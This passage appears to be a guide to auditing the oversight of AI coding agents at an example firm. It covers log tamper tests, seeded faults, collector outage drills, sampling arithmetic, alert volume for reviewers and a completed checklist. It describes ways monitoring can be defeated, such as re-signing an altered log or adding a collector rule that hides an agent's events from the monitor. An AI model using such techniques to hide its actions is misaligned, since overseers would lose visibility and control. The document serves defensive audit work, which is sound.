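The board first approves the test in writing, naming the tester, the systems and the hours. The tester then sits with one person from each role, who uses their own login to try to edit a test entry, overwrite it, delete it and shorten its retention period. At the example firm, this makes 32 attempts, four from each of the logins of an engineer, a coding agent, the harness, the collector, the monitor, a security analyst, an IT administrator and the owner of the cloud account.

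The store must refuse all 32 attempts and raise an alert for each. If the administrator can delete the entry, the storage lock is missing or too weak. A refusal without an alert means someone could keep trying unnoticed. The tester should first check that each command works on an unprotected file, because a mistyped command would fail even without a lock.

To find out who has gained access since the last check, the tester needs a list the system produces, not a spreadsheet a manager maintains. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest checking an inventory of agents and their credentials against the login system, the store of secret keys and the gateway's settings. Every new name needs an approval on file, and nobody may hold two duties that the matrix keeps apart. Failures usually come from job changes, since people often gain new permissions and keep their old ones. Ross and Pillitteri's procedures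 include checking that account managers hear of each transfer within a set time.

### Altered records

Internal audit copies one day's log, then changes, removes and adds entries in the copy. Hash verification must reject the altered copy. If it doesn't, the verification software is faulty or skips part of the log.

The tester next recomputes the hashes and signs the altered copy with a test key, so that the copy passes its own verification. Zhao has proposed, but not run, a test that includes re-signing a trimmed log. The witness's checkpoint must still expose the altered copy, and if it doesn't, nobody is comparing the log with the checkpoint.

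Reconciliation with the second writer needs a larger test. Internal audit takes the records of 120 runs and seeds one fault in each of 60, without telling the staff who run the comparison which 60. The faults must be subtle, because crude ones make the check look better than it is. Dai and colleagues needed five rounds of repairs before their alterations stopped standing out.

In the test on three harnesses, their own comparison caught 97 per cent of the alterations. A tool with that detection rate would find all 60 seeded faults only about one time in six, so a pass mark of 60 would usually fail it. The firm could accept 57 if someone explains each miss, but it would then have to claim a lower detection rate. A score of 60 supports a claim of at least 95 per cent, because a worse tool would score that well less than one time in 20. By the same standard, a score of 57 supports only about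 88 per cent. Both figures apply only to faults like the seeded ones.

The firm should also count how many of the 60 clean runs the comparison flags. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to report their detection and false-flag rates together or not at all. Zhao describes a benchmark that shows why a single score can mislead. It tests methods for finding agents with excessive permissions and gives each a score from 0 to 1, which both misses and false alarms lower. A rule that flagged every agent scored 0.601, not far below the 0.654 of five real rules combined.

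Zhao would also score correct "undecidable" verdicts. If the tester removes an hour of the authorisation server's log from the copy, the check should identify the missing hour. It fails if it reports that nobody approved the actions in that hour.

### Collector drills and restoration

NIST's control AU-5, which csf.tools' *AU-5* reproduces, requires an organisation to alert named people within a set time when logging fails. A firm that promises only to alert them "promptly" therefore fails the requirement before its collector is even tested. In its own *AU-5*, the security vendor UpGuard recommends simulating full disks, crashed software and broken network connections at least once a year, because an alert rule that has never fired may not work.

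At the example firm, the tester switches off the collector at 3 a.m. on a Sunday without warning the staff on duty. The alarm should sound after about three minutes, when three test events have failed to arrive, and a person should respond within 15 minutes. A late response probably means the alert went to someone asleep or to a mailbox that nobody reads at weekends. After the restart, the event numbers must have no gap. A gap means the disk buffer is too small or doesn't work.

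A harder drill adds a collector rule that hides one agent's events from the monitor for an hour, while the tester keeps a copy so that nothing is lost. The test events won't reveal that the agent's events are missing, but someone should notice within the hour.

The procedure should also include the firm's quarterly restoration test. The tester should preferably pick a day from before the last change of signing key, and should get the checkpoint directly from the witness, since the firm could have altered its own copy. If the restored log doesn't match the checkpoint, the backup is damaged or someone has rewritten the log. The firm could run the collector drills on the same schedule and after any major change. NIST's control SI-4(9) covers regular testing of monitoring tools but leaves the frequency to the organisation, according to myctrl.tools' *SI-4(9) Testing Of Monitoring Tools And Mechanisms*.

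### Following one finding to the board

Internal audit picks a serious finding from the monitor's alert queue and follows it towards the board. It should start from the queue because the board's papers contain only findings that reached the board. The auditor lists everyone who handled the finding and asks each of them separately whether they could have closed, delayed or reworded it, and who could have told them to. The auditor then compares the first written version with the one the board read.

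The firm passes if no single person could have stopped the finding and nobody in engineering could have changed its wording. If it fails, the reporting line runs through someone who may have a reason to keep quiet. At OpenAI, tracing the May warning about the message board in this way would have shown where it stopped before reaching the leaders who handled the July outage.

One trace can't show how often findings get lost. The firm could seed 20 findings, count how many arrive, and use the resulting rate in place of the 60 per cent reporting rate that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed. If 12 arrived, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent.

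### How many records to sample

Nobody can read a million calls a day, so the auditor draws a random sample. If a share f of events is faulty, the chance that n random picks include none of them is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, the auditor needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

With f at 1 per cent, this gives 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 picks. If all 299 are sound, the firm can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of events are faulty. Nearly 10,000 calls a day could still be faulty.

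The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. An auditor who notices only half of them, about the rate at which Claude noticed careful alterations, needs 598 picks. The picks must also be independent. With 5,000 runs a day, a run averages 200 calls. Calls in one run tend to share the same faults, so an auditor who read two whole runs would see about 400 calls but might learn little more than from two picks.

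Random sampling works badly for rare events. If ten of a day's million calls are harmful, an evaluator would have to sample about 259,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Reading them at one minute each would take 4,300 hours, and the evaluator in the earlier example read 400 calls a day. The firm should therefore check every irreversible action, such as the 140 database changes in November, and sample only the rest.

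The choice of log to sample also matters. To test completeness, the auditor picks 299 calls from the gateway's log and looks for each in the harness's log. Sampling from the harness's log and checking against the gateway's tests occurrence, which is the term used in ISA 315, an international auditing standard that Zhao cites, to mean that the recorded events happened.

### How many alerts people can read

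In the same test on three harnesses, Dai and colleagues' check for invented or altered entries flagged none of 84 clean records. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/84) ≈ 3.5%

because at that rate, 84 clean records would pass without an alarm one time in 20. Each record covers one run, so 3.5 per cent of the example firm's 5,000 daily runs would be 175 false alarms. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take 2,995 clean records without an alarm.

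The monitor judges each call separately, which makes its workload much larger. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it raises 1,000 false alerts a day, which take 83 hours to review at five minutes each. If a reviewer can do six hours of careful reading a day, the firm needs 14 reviewers on duty. Covering weekends brings the total to about 20 reviewers, or one for every ten engineers.

Suppose 20 calls a day are harmful, and the monitor catches 16 of them but also raises 1,000 false alerts. Only 1.6 per cent of the alerts would be real, so most of the reviewers' work would be wasted. A reviewer who has just closed 60 false alerts may well close the next one without reading it properly.

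It is better to start from the number of reviewers the firm can afford. Two reviewers can read 144 alerts a day, so the false-alarm rate must stay below about 0.014 per cent, or one in 7,000 calls. To reach that rate, the firm can exempt a harmless command that causes many false alerts, group alerts from the same run into one case, and keep a low threshold only for dangerous actions. Raising the threshold for everything is a worse option because it misses real problems. In the earlier example, cutting 300 alerts to 120 would save 15 hours of review a day but miss about nine of them. The firm should also plant a few known problems among the daily alerts to see whether reviewers still notice them. If reviewers still can't keep up after these changes, the board has to pay for more of them or let the agents do less.

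### The completed checklist

Internal audit at the example firm might report these results for a test on 8–13 November 2026:

| Test | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of change from eight logins | 32 refusals and 32 alerts | 32 refusals and 32 alerts | Pass |
| Access since the last check | Every new name approved; nobody holds duties the matrix separates | 11 new names, all approved; one engineer still an IT administrator | **Fail** |
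| Altered copy, then re-signed copy | Hashes expose the first; witness's checkpoint exposes the second | Both exposed | Pass |
| 60 seeded faults and 60 clean runs | At least 57 faults found; at most one clean run flagged | 58 found; none flagged | Pass |
| Collector switched off, Sunday 3 a.m. | Response within 15 minutes; no events lost | Six minutes; none lost | Pass |
| One agent's events hidden for an hour | Someone notices within an hour | Noticed after four days, at the weekly comparison | **Fail** |
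| Restoration of 14 May | Root matches the witness's checkpoint | Match | Pass |
| One finding followed to the board | No single person could stop it; engineering could not reword it | Six people handled it; none could close it alone or change engineering's copy of it unseen | Pass |
| 299 calls from the gateway's log | All in the harness's log | All found | Pass |
| Alerts over the previous four weeks | At most 144 a day | 139 on the busiest day | Pass |

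The two failures are more serious together. The engineer had moved from IT to a product team in August but kept the old role, which could change the collector's settings without the approval that the firm's rules require. The engineer could therefore have hidden an agent's events for most of a week before anyone noticed, and a board that heard only "eight out of ten" would not know about this risk.

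IT removed the role the same day, and internal audit reviewed every change the login had made since August. The personnel department now tells account managers about each transfer within one working day. Internal audit will compare the next quarter's transfers with the access list, and the item stays marked as failed until then.

To fix the other failure, the security team now checks every ten minutes whether the gateway and the store show the same number of calls from each agent. It takes the gateway's count directly from the gateway, because a collector rule could discard the gateway's events too. When internal audit repeated the drill, the alert arrived after 12 minutes.
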